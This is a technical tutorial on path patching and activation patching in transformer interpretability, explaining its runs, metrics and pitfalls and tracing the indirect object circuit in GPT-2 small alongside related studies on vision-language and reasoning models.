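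A high attention score often requires both a suitable query and a suitable key. Suppose the counterfactual for an induction prompt [A][B] … [A] replaces every token. Restoring the previous-token head's original output puts the information that A came before B back at B's position, but the final token is no longer A, so its query no longer matches and the induction head's attention to B does not return. With the narrower counterfactual [C][B] … [A], the query is still right, and restoring the same output should bring the attention back. Whether a sender counts as sufficient therefore depends on the counterfactual as well as on the sender.

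*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) expresses the difference between patching and removal algebraically. In its simplified model, component i has an activation α_i that depends on the prompt and a fixed weight β_i. Removing the component from prompt B takes away β_i α_i(B). Patching in its activation from prompt A changes the result in proportion to β_i (α_i(A) − α_i(B)). Neither quantity bounds the other. If the activation is 5 on both prompts and the weight is 1, removal takes away 5 and patching changes nothing. A head that only detects numbers would behave this way when one number replaces another.

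A successful denoising result is also weaker evidence about location than it seems. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained transformers on two copying rules and built counterfactuals by relabelling the examples in the prompt according to the other rule. For one of the rules, restoring the original keys and values in the second layer's attention returned accuracy to normal. This shows that the keys and values together carry enough information, but not which earlier component supplied it.

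Symmetrical prompts can also make a patch look more effective than it is. If swapping the names turns a logit difference of 3.56 into −3.56, any patch that breaks the model and leaves both names with equal logits will appear to restore half of the behaviour. Checking the two logits separately exposes this, as do control patches. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* repeats its patches with outputs from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens, and also with the same number of random heads at the same positions. It attributes a recovery to the circuit only if it exceeds the recovery from both controls.

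### Measuring at the receiver or at the output

The most relevant measurement for finding what feeds a particular head is one taken at that head. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest, for example, using a Name Mover head's attention to the correct name as the metric.

The attention weight can barely change even when the removed component matters, because softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a head attends to one of two positions, and the correct one leads by 6 in score, giving it a weight of 0.998. Removing a sender that contributes 2 to the lead reduces the weight only to 0.982. If the lead was 1, removing the same contribution reduces the weight from 0.73 to 0.27. The difference in scores falls by 2 in both cases, so it is worth recording as well. For V-composition, the researcher has to measure the head's output instead.

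Measuring the final answer shows whether the sender's effect on the receiver matters for the behaviour, but the sender may also affect the answer without going through the receiver. Other heads may also compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. So a receiver can lose its input completely while the answer barely changes.

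One way to connect the two measurements is to alter the sender in two runs, letting the receiver recompute in the first and holding its output at the original value in the second. The second run contains only the effect that bypasses the receiver, so the difference between the runs is the effect that passes through the receiver, including any contribution from intermediate heads.

The measured effect of a sender on a receiver is easier to use in an account of the whole circuit if changing the receiver's output affects the answer by the same amount whether or not the sender has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this on twelve pairs of S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers in GPT-2 small. They recorded the logit difference with neither head's output altered, with each altered while the other was held fixed, and with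 both altered. In the median run, altering the S-Inhibition head changed the Name Mover's effect by 2.62 percent of its typical size, although individual combinations could differ by much more. A repeat on 24 new prompts also found small changes, but a planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive, so Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. The result supports adding up the two heads' effects on the answer, but the experiment does not test whether the S-Inhibition head influences the Name Mover's output, because the researchers fixed that output themselves.

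### Choosing a measure of the answer

The logit difference is usually the best metric for a choice between two known answers. It isolates that choice and, unlike probability, changes roughly in proportion to what components add to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

Probability can also fail to reveal harmful heads because it cannot fall below zero. Using this metric, Zhang and Nanda missed head 11.10 in GPT-2 small, one of two heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name. On their counterfactual prompts, the right name for the original sentence had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could hardly lower it further. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference instead.

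Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when the top answer changes. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of Huang's copying examples right, a score that can stay high even if an ablation greatly reduces the model's confidence. It got none of the arithmetic examples right, so that score can't fall. Larger models can have a similar problem when the test uses random tokens. In Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B start with accuracies of 4.05 and 1.00 percent on an induction test, so even an ablation that completely destroys the ability can lower the score by only a few points.

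KL divergence suits cases without a single right answer, such as the number ranges. It measures changes in any direction, which makes a harmful component hard to miss but also picks up changes unrelated to the question. In the number-range table, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could not have told from the KL figures alone that noise affected whether the completion was a number, while substitution affected which number it was. They also needed the share of numerical completions.

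### Choosing the token positions

A head writes an output at every position, but usually only one or two positions matter for a given edge. Replacing the output at every position is a reasonable first step, and Zhang and Nanda do this in their search for indirect object heads. But it combines effects from different routes. Wang and colleagues instead treat each pair of a head and a position as a separate unit. Their circuit uses 26 heads but only 1.1 percent of the possible head-position pairs.

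The patch should be applied at the destination position to test query composition, and at the source position to test key or value composition. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions, or the patch will put information about one word at the position of another.

In the induction example, the previous-token head's output matters at B because the induction head uses the mark there to attend to B. Patching in the output from [C][B] … [A] at B alone should reduce that attention. Patching the previous-token head at an unrelated position should not, and if it does, the mark at B can't be the whole explanation.

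## Path patching step by step

Path patching changes a single edge, as subtracting a sender from one of the receiver's inputs does, but it replaces the sender's output with the one from a run on a counterfactual prompt. The model has therefore produced each part of the receiver's input in some run, though the parts may not have occurred together. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the indirect object circuit, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended it to hypotheses about many paths at once.

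### The four runs

Path patching needs an original prompt, a counterfactual prompt of the same length, a sender and one input of a receiver. The steps below use the receiver's query as the example.

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from run 1 and holding every other head at its output from run 2. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation compute as usual. At the receiver, compute the query from the stream as it now stands and save it. The receiver's own output stays frozen like that of the other heads.
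4. Run the original prompt once more, with the sender back to normal and no head frozen, but insert the saved query into the receiver. Everything after the receiver responds as it normally would.

The effect of the edge is the logit difference in run 2 minus the logit difference in run 4. A positive result means the edge helps the model choose the right name, and a negative result means it hurts. Wang and colleagues average this over more than 200 pairs of prompts. To find heads that act on the prediction directly, they use the final state of the residual stream as the receiver.

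Run 3 is not enough by itself because the sender's altered vector stays in the stream after the receiver, where it can affect later MLPs and the final prediction, while the receiver's own output is frozen and doesn't reflect the change. Run 4 removes the alteration everywhere except in the receiver's query.

### What freezing the other heads does

With the other heads frozen, only the sender and the MLPs after it can change the stream that reaches the receiver. If i is the sender and m runs over the MLPs between the two, the change is

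x′(p) − x(p) = [o_i′(p) − o_i(p)] + Σ_m [o_m′(p) − o_m(p)]

The sender can have an effect through another head P only if P's output changes. In run 3, that output is fixed at its original value regardless of P's input, so the sender has no effect through P.

Freezing also keeps the change at one token position, since only heads move information between positions. If the sender's output changes at S2, the stream at END does not change. So even if run 3 replaces the sender's output at every position, a researcher can test a single position by saving the receiver's input only there.

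### A worked example

Suppose a receiver divides its attention between two positions. Attending fully to position 1 would add 4 to the logit difference, and attending fully to position 2 would subtract 4. If position 1's attention score is s higher than position 2's, its softmax weight exceeds position 2's by tanh(s/2), so the receiver contributes 4 tanh(s/2) to the logit difference.

An earlier head A adds 2 to the lead by writing into the receiver's query. A also feeds another head, P, which uses A's output to add 1 more. On the counterfactual prompt, both contributions are zero.

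| Change | Lead s | Receiver's output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.62 | – |
| Patch the edge from A to the receiver | 1 | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| Patch the edge from P to the receiver | 2 | 3.05 | 0.57 |
| Replace A everywhere | 0 | 0 | 3.62 |

In the second row, P still adds 1 because run 3 froze it. In the last row, P receives A's counterfactual output, so P's contribution disappears too.

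The two edge effects add up to about 2.3, less than the total of 3.62. The difference can't be attributed to either edge alone, because the receiver's output flattens out as s grows. Reducing a lead from 3 to 2 therefore lowers the output much less than reducing it from 1 to 0. Patching P's edge lowers the output by 0.57 when A's edge is intact, but by 1.85 when A's edge is already patched.

Running the test in the other direction produces the opposite error. If the researcher starts from the counterfactual prompt and restores one edge at a time, A's edge raises the output from 0 to 3.05 and P's edge raises it from 0 to 1.85. The two increases add up to about 4.9, more than the total. A looks about three times as important as P in the first test and 1.6 times as important in the second.

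The scores themselves do add up, with A supplying 2 and P supplying 1 of the lead of 3. This is another reason to record the receiver's attention scores in run 3 as well as the logit difference in run 4. But the scores don't add up when one sender acts through the query and another through the key, because the query and key are multiplied together.

Patching several edges in the same run measures their combined effect directly, without adding up their separate effects. *How To Do Patching Fast*, which describes an efficient implementation, points out that patching all the edges that leave a component is the same as replacing that component everywhere. In the example, A has two outgoing edges, to the receiver and to P. Patching both brings the output to 0, as in the last row of the table.

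### Recomputing or freezing the MLPs

If P were an MLP instead of a head, Wang and colleagues' version of the method would let P respond to the change in A. Patching the "direct" edge from A would then reduce the lead to 0, and the measured effect would be 3.62 instead of 1.77.

In GPT-2 small, there are six MLPs between a sender in layer 3 and a receiver in layer 9. The signal can pass through any subset of them in order, which gives 64 routes, and Wang and colleagues' version treats them all as one edge. This suits studying how heads move information, because it credits a head even when an MLP has to convert its output into a form the receiver can use. It is less suitable for finding where the model computes something, because an MLP that performs the computation never appears as a separate component.

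*How To Do Patching Fast* uses the name "edge patching" only for the stricter version, in which the MLPs stay frozen too. The change in the receiver's input then equals the change in the sender's output, so run 3 is unnecessary. The researcher adds o_i′(p) − o_i(p) to the stored stream, applies the receiver's layer normalisation and computes the query. This shortcut works when each component normalises its own copy of the stream, as in GPT-2, but not in models such as BERT, which normalise the running stream itself between layers.

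Running both versions is often worthwhile. If a sender has a large effect with the MLPs recomputed and almost none with them frozen, its signal reaches the receiver through an MLP, so the MLPs are the next senders to test. The first MLP is especially worth testing. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how larger models solve small logic problems, found that most MLPs had little effect on the answer, but the first had more. Following earlier work, the paper attributes this to the first MLP acting as an extension of the token embedding.

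### Layer normalisation

Wang and colleagues also recompute layer normalisation in run 3. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the normalisation before a head as part of that head. Changing a sender can therefore rescale the receiver's input from every other component.

Suppose replacing A's vector in the worked example reduces the spread of the stream by 10 percent. The receiver now divides by a smaller number, so P's contribution grows from 1 to 1.11 and the output is 2.02 instead of 1.85. This change in scale offsets part of the effect of removing A, but is unrelated to the information A carried.

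Freezing the scale at its original value removes this side effect and keeps the scores additive, which makes senders easier to compare. Recomputing the scale shows what the receiver would do with the altered stream. The two versions should usually give similar results, because a counterfactual output tends to have about the same norm as the original. A large difference suggests that the replacement is unusual and needs a closer look.

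### Counting the runs

A receiver in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting layers from 0, has 108 heads in earlier layers. For each pair of prompts, runs 1 and 2 only need to be done once, but runs 3 and 4 have to be repeated for each sender. Testing one input of the receiver so takes 2 + 2 × 108 = 218 runs per pair, or 43,600 runs for 200 pairs.

Run 3 can save the query, key and value inputs at once, because the frozen receiver does not pass any of them on. Only run 4 has to be repeated for each input, so testing all three takes 434 runs per pair, compared with 650 if only runs 1 and 2 were shared. With the MLPs frozen, the shortcut removes run 3, and testing one input takes only 110 runs.

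Many of these runs are also partial. Run 4 is identical to run 2 up to the receiver, so it can start at layer 9 and compute only the last three of the twelve layers. It can also skip the token positions before the first change, since later tokens never affect earlier ones.

These savings are not enough when the receiver is unknown. GPT-2 small has 28,512 edges from one head to an input of another, so testing each separately would take about 57,000 runs per pair of prompts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names the number of candidate paths as the method's main limitation. In practice, researchers start with the heads that affect the answer directly and work backwards, or use a method that takes less compute to choose which edges to test.

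Mistakes in the code can waste all this effort, but some results are known in advance and make good checks:

- If the original prompt serves as its own counterfactual, no edge should have any effect.
- A sender in the same layer as the receiver, or a later one, should have exactly zero effect.
- Altering a sender only at S2 should leave a query at END unchanged in run 3.
- Patching every edge that leaves a sender, with MLPs counted as separate components, should match an ordinary activation patch.

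### Testing queries, keys and values separately

The relevant positions are the same as in activation patching: the destination for the query, and the source for the key or value. The indirect object task provides an example of each:

| Receiver's input | Receiver | Position of the tested input |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Name Movers, which attend from END to the names | END |
| Key | Induction heads, which attend from S2 to the token after S1 | The token after S1 |
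| Value | S-Inhibition heads, which attend from END to S2 | S2 |

A sender can have opposite effects through two of the receiving head's inputs. Wang and colleagues found that two heads that detect repeated names help the model through the values of the S-Inhibition heads but hurt it through their keys. A test that changed both inputs together would have measured only the net effect.

Separate tests can also miss something, because the score multiplies the query by the key. If a sender changes the query by Δq and the key by Δk, the new score is

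(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) = q·k + Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk

The query test measures the second term and the key test measures the third, but neither includes the last. A final test with both inputs changed will show whether that term matters.

Before testing any senders, it helps to replace the receiver's whole query, key or value with its counterfactual version. This takes one run per input and indicates which of the three to trace. *A Implies B* did this for heads in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The prompt lists some rules and facts, such as "A or B implies C" and "A is true", and asks for the truth value of one variable. The counterfactual asks about a different variable. For one head in layer 19, replacing the query had a large effect. This head attends from the variable in the question to the rule that determines it, with over 85 percent of its attention on that rule's conclusion. For a head in layer 23,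 only the value mattered. This head attends to the variable in the question whichever variable that is, and the information it reads there depends on earlier heads.

Replacing the keys had almost no effect, but the keys may still matter. The rules and facts come before the question, and a token cannot be affected by later tokens, so changing the question leaves every key in the rules and facts unchanged. Testing those keys requires a counterfactual that changes the earlier text, for example by swapping the order of the rules.

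### A vision-language model

A well-chosen pair of prompts can make each input of a head produce a different answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it. The question might be "What is the letter inside the star?" The counterfactual image has the same shapes in a different order, with four new letters, and the counterfactual question asks about another shape.

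The model first identifies the relevant panel and reads the letter later. To study the first step, the researchers altered heads at the token that names the shape ("star" in this example). They tested all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 pairs of prompts, used another 100 pairs to decide how many heads to keep, and measured the results on 500 new pairs.

| Taken from the counterfactual run | Letter the model then gives, always from the original image | Share of cases |
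|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The one inside the shape named in the counterfactual question | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | The one in the panel where the counterfactual image has the star | 83.1% |
| Both of these | The one in the panel that answers the counterfactual question in the counterfactual image | 95.0% |
| Image values read by 16 heads | The original answer | 95.4% |

The queries therefore carry the request, and the keys carry the arrangement of the shapes. This result is much more specific than showing that the head matters, because damaging the head would not make the model answer correctly for a different shape. The values in the last row may still be essential, even though replacing them changes nothing. Gandikota and colleagues explain that these values carry a panel's location, which is the same in both images.

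These patches replace whole inputs and do not identify which senders produced them. The researchers came closer to path patching when they traced the result to the next group of heads. The 16 heads in the last row, which they call binding heads, write the chosen location at the word "star". Another 16, the relay heads, act at the colon where the answer begins. The researchers gave the binding heads their counterfactual outputs in one run and saved the values that the relay heads would read at "star". They then inserted only those values into an otherwise normal run, much as in run 4, and the model's answer changed to the counterfactual panel in 89.0 percent of cases. When they altered the binding heads but gave the relay heads their original values, the model gave the original answer in 99.8 percent of cases.

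This is strong evidence that the location passes through the relay heads' values at that token. It does not establish a direct edge from the binding heads to the relay heads, because the researchers let the other heads' outputs change in the first run. The binding heads are in layers 15 to 21 and most of the relay heads are in layers 19 to 23, so some other head could process the signal in between.

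The same model gives a real example of separate effects that do not add up. A third group, the gaze heads, reads the letter from the image at the colon. Blocking their view of the image left 88.2 percent of answers correct, because tokens between "star" and the colon had also read the letter. Blocking almost every other view of the image left 95.1 percent correct. Either route alone is therefore nearly enough, but blocking both left only 2.6 percent correct.

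### Heads that share keys and values

In GPT-2 small, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. Most recent models use grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but several heads share one set of keys and values. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images, has 28 heads and 4 sets of keys and values per layer, so seven heads share each set. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model in Gandikota and colleagues' study, has 32 heads and 8 sets per layer.

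Query patches work as before, but key patches are ambiguous. Changing a shared key in Qwen3-VL-8B alters the attention of four heads, any of which could be the cause if the answer changes.

Gandikota and colleagues avoid this by recalculating one head's attention scores with the counterfactual keys while the other three heads keep the original ones. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* notes that the software library TransformerLens allows the same thing by giving each head its own copy of the shared matrices. The same approach works for values.

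Changing one head's copy of the shared key tests whether that head depends on the sender. But the model itself always gives the four heads the same key, so the researcher should also patch the key for the whole group to learn what happens when the sender really changes. If changing one head's copy accounts for most of the group's effect, that head is the one to study. If no single copy has much effect but patching the whole group does, the heads are probably doing similar work.

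Sharing keys and values also reduces the number of inputs to test at the group level. A layer of Qwen3-VL-8B has 48 separate inputs (32 queries, 8 keys and 8 values), compared with 96 if every head had its own key and value.

### Testing several receivers as a group

Several heads often do the same job, so patching the input of just one may have little effect because the others still supply the answer. The researcher can instead treat these heads as one receiver, saving the chosen input of each in run 3 and inserting all the saved inputs in run 4. This takes no more runs than testing a single head.

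The receivers do not pass the change to one another in this procedure. In GPT-2 small, two of the Name Movers are in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10. Run 3 freezes all three, so the saved query of the layer 10 head contains the sender's change but no change caused by the layer 9 heads.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used this approach to repeat the indirect object analysis in the larger GPT-2 medium. They grouped five heads that copy names to the output and tested which earlier heads affect their queries. Using different subsets of the five made no noticeable difference. A sixth head, which lowers the score of the name it attends to, depended on a mostly different set of senders. Including it in the group would have mixed two mechanisms, so it's sensible to test at least some receivers individually before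 relying on a group result.

The same receivers can also have different senders on different tasks. Merullo and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium on a second task, naming the colour of one of three objects described in the prompt. Many of the same heads copy the answer on both tasks. On the indirect object task, these heads' queries depend mainly on three heads in layers 12 and 13 that steer attention away from the repeated name. On the colour task, those three heads slightly hurt performance, and three others in layers 11 and 12 do most to direct attention to the right colour.

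Merullo and colleagues tested the role of these three heads by stopping them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 percent, close to the one in three expected from guessing among the colours. When they did the same to random heads from those layers, accuracy was 49.9 percent. The heads that feed a given head therefore depend on the task as well as the model, so a list of senders should always include the task on which the researchers found them.

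### Links between heads in reasoning traces

Newer studies apply these methods to text in which a model reasons step by step. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies five models with roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters. The prompt contains a few worked examples of deduction from facts and rules, followed by a new problem. At each step the model must choose a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. The models were least certain at the tokens that express these three decisions.

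The researchers first used activation patching to find the heads that matter for each decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, 30 of the 1,024 heads were enough to restore nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a premise or a rule. The same share of heads worked about as well in the other models, although it restored only about 60 to 85 percent for the decision to stop adding premises. Heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their effects were weaker and more spread out.

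Nguyen and colleagues then measured the links between the selected heads. They replaced a sender's output with its counterfactual output, let the rest of the model recompute, saved the receiver's altered output and inserted it into a new run on the original prompt. They call this total-effect path patching and, unlike Wang and colleagues, freeze nothing between sender and receiver. In one model, the strongest links for matching a rule's conditions included one from a reading head in layer 10 to a decision head in layer 14.

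In the worked example, freezing nothing adds the route through P to the link from A to the receiver, which raises the link's effect from 1.77 to 3.62. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly describe their links as causal dependencies that may run through other heads or MLPs.

The size of a link is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues measure it at the model's output, so a sender that completely controls a weak receiver scores lower than one that slightly alters a powerful receiver. They save the receiver's whole output, so the result doesn't show whether the sender acted through the query, key or value.

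These links are still useful for narrowing the search. The study's diagrams show only the ten strongest, and retesting those ten with the other heads frozen would take 22 runs per pair of prompts for one input, or 42 for all three. If a link still showed up, that would be good evidence of a direct edge, though the effect could still pass through the MLPs in between. If it didn't, the next step would be to look for the head that carries the signal between the link's two ends.

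## A full trace: the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit is the founding example of this kind of tracing. They started from GPT-2 small's output, used path patching to find the heads that affect it directly, and then worked backward through the heads that feed those until they reached heads with simple functions near the start of the network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still counts indirect object identification among the most studied tasks in the field.

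At every step, the original prompt was a sentence from the task, such as one beginning "When Mary and John went to the store". The counterfactual prompt had the same wording but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

| Edge tested | Heads found | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|
| From each head at END to the output | Name Movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0; Negative Name Movers 10.7 and 11.10 | From END to the names |
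| To the Name Movers' queries at END | S-Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | From END to S2 |
| To the S-Inhibition heads' values at S2 | Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0; induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 | From S2 to S1, or to the token after S1 |
| To the induction heads' keys at the token after S1 | Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 | From each token to the one before |

The full circuit has 26 heads. Of the other eleven, three act through the S-Inhibition heads' keys, and eight are backups that take over when the Name Movers fail.

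### Heads that write the answer

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the output. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads help the model choose the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

This shows that the heads matter but not what they do. Wang and colleagues suspected that the three helpful heads attend to a name and copy it. On average, these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on IO. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

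The researchers also tested what the heads write, independently of where they attend. They took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, and multiplied it by a head's W_OV matrix to see what the head would write if it attended only to that name. For each of the three heads, the same name was among the five highest logits in over 95 percent of cases, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names in general, which is why they are called Name Movers.

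The two harmful heads, called Negative Name Movers, also attend to names but lower the names' logits. With the sign of W_OV reversed, they scored 98 percent on the copying check, against 12 percent for an average head. The researchers speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces its training loss when it is wrong.

### What steers the Name Movers

The next step was to find out why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the copying check had already shown what the heads do with them. They also argued that the keys were unlikely to matter much, since IO comes early in the sentence, so the query at END was the remaining input to trace.

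Later tokens never affect earlier ones, so the keys of the two names in the opening clause can't contain information about which name will be repeated. These keys must still differ by the names' identity or order, or no query could favour one name over the other. The key at S2 can contain information about the repetition, because it has already happened by then.

Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a large effect through the queries. Patching all four edges at once made the Name Movers attend more to S1 and less to IO, which is why these four are called S-Inhibition heads. On average, the S-Inhibition heads place 0.51 of their attention on S2, the second "John".

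### Token and position signals

An S-Inhibition head could steer the Name Movers away from "John" in two ways. Its output could identify the name to avoid or the position to avoid, such as that of the second name in the sentence. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. In an ordinary prompt, both signals indicate the same word.

To separate the signals, the researchers built six datasets in which each signal was either left alone or changed. They ran the model on these sentences, recorded the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads, and inserted those outputs into a run on the original prompt. They used ordinary activation patching because path patching would have frozen the interactions among the later heads.

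The names below illustrate the six cases for the original prompt "Mary and John … John". The logit difference is always the logit for Mary minus the logit for John.

| Sentence supplying the patch | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference | Value from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
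| John and Mary … Mary | Inverted | Original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | Original | Inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | Unrelated | Inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The last column comes from a simple formula that fits the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted signal. The average error is about 7 percent of the original logit difference. All six measured values are slightly above the fitted ones, so adding a constant of about 0.28 would improve the fit without changing the comparison between the signals.

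The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When the two conflict, as in the fourth row, the model favors "John" even though the token signal marks "John" as the name to avoid. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own sentences and obtained similar weights, 2.005 for position and 0.768 for token, with a constant of 0.048.

They also tried to assign each signal to particular heads. The best assignment gave position to 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and token to 8.10. However, 7.9 alone matched the token signal about as well as 8.10, with mean squared errors of 2.80 for 7.9 and 2.82 for 8.10. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives direct evidence that 8.10 also carries position. It replaced this head's output with a multiple of one fixed vector taken from the head's weights. Depending on the multiple, Name Mover 9.9 avoided either the first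 name or the second, whatever the names were. The two signals therefore seem to share heads but use different directions in their outputs. Consistent with this, Mueller and colleagues got lower errors (2.20 for position and 2.08 for token) when they looked for directions within heads instead of using whole heads.

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-Inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, yet their output encodes the position of S1, so some earlier head must have moved that information to S2. Wang and colleagues tested the query, key and value inputs of the S-Inhibition heads. They found the largest effect through the values and no significant direct effect through the queries.

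Four heads had a clear helpful effect through the values at S2. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and the researchers called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend as induction heads do, from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John".

To check these roles outside the task, the researchers gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the previous occurrence of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest prefix-matching scores, and among the 20 that most increased the logit of the correct next token.

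Some heads in the circuit have less clear roles. The three that contribute through the S-Inhibition heads' keys (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) resemble duplicate-token or induction heads but spread their attention more widely. Head 0.10 does not behave like a duplicate-token head on random tokens, so a search using only random tokens would have missed it. In ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but if that token is a name that has already appeared, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

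The researchers then tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves did. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8 percent as large.

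These heads therefore supply most of the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The simplest explanation is that the S-Inhibition heads read the token signal directly from the embedding of "John" at S2. The trace could not confirm this because it included only attention heads as senders.

### What feeds the induction heads

If heads 5.5 and 6.9 use the standard induction mechanism, a previous-token head should have marked "went" as following "John". Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at "went" and found two, 2.2 and 4.11. On the random sequences, these two attended to the preceding token more than any other heads did.

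If the induction heads used position arithmetic instead, some earlier head should affect their queries at S2. The researchers tested this and found no significant effect, which favours the textbook mechanism on this task.

A textbook induction head at the second "John" would promote "went" as the next token, but in this circuit the S-Inhibition heads use the output of these heads to determine which name to suppress.

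### What the original trace left open

Wang and colleagues list several checks that they did not carry out, some for lack of time:

- They did not examine the weights of the duplicate-token heads to see whether W_QK matches identical tokens and W_OV copies information about position.
- They did not repeat Elhage and colleagues' analysis of the weights for the induction heads, which would have tested copying and K-composition more thoroughly.
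- They did not investigate how the induction heads' output becomes a position signal.
- They could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to S2.
- They did not work out what the MLPs do. The model still performs well without any single MLP except the first, but without all the later ones its logit difference falls to −1.1.

The researchers also did not know exactly what the position signal represents. Adding text before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal does not depend on absolute position. They expected it to encode the distance between S1 and S2.

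In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions, called features, which are often easier to interpret. Three features in the attention output of layer 5 had a notable effect on the task. They responded to repeated words, and specifically to whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and".

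Kissane and colleagues then tested this idea without the autoencoder. They changed the names and added text before the sentence and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". They then replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from the changed sentences. The model kept 93 percent of its logit difference, where 0 percent is the result of zeroing those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 percent.

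This is strong evidence against the distance explanation, since the first test changed the distance and had little effect. It also suggests how induction heads could produce the signal. They attend to the token after S1, which is "and" when the subject is the first name and some other word when it is the second, so the information they copy to S2 could indicate the order of the names. The 43 percent that remained after the change to "alongside" suggests that "and" is not the only cue, or that the model treats "alongside" as a partial substitute.

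### If the trace had stopped at the Name Movers

The Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to, and earlier heads determine which name that is. The last row of the table of six cases shows this. The prompt still says "Mary and John … John", but when the S-Inhibition heads' output is replaced, the Name Movers attend to "John" and copy it. After the first step, a researcher would have known only that three late heads attend to the right name, copy it and raise the model's score, and could easily have concluded that these heads identify the indirect object. The first step was enough to support the narrower claim that they copy names, and the rest of the trace did not overturn it.

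Tracing further also led to the prediction that, if the model avoids repeated names, repeating the indirect object should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tried prompts in which an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", mentions the indirect object a second time before the clause in which John gives something to someone. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent on the ordinary task. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

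Stopping early is even riskier when the heads have been chosen by their attention patterns alone. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studied the task in three models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia, ablating the heads that attend like Name Movers improved performance by 7 percentage points, while ablating the previous-token heads reduced it by 82 points. In OLMo, ablating the previous-token heads improved performance by 6 points, and the important heads were late heads that attend to the subject and lower its logit. The GPT-2 circuit is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter in another model, though these findings do not undermine the GPT-2 result itself, because Wang and colleagues chose the Name Movers by their measured effect on the output.

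### The same heads on a different task

If S-Inhibition heads control Name Movers in general, they should do so on other tasks too. An earlier study by Merullo and colleagues tested this on the coloured-objects task in GPT-2 medium, which has a similar indirect object circuit. The model always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but didn't help much, because they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example.

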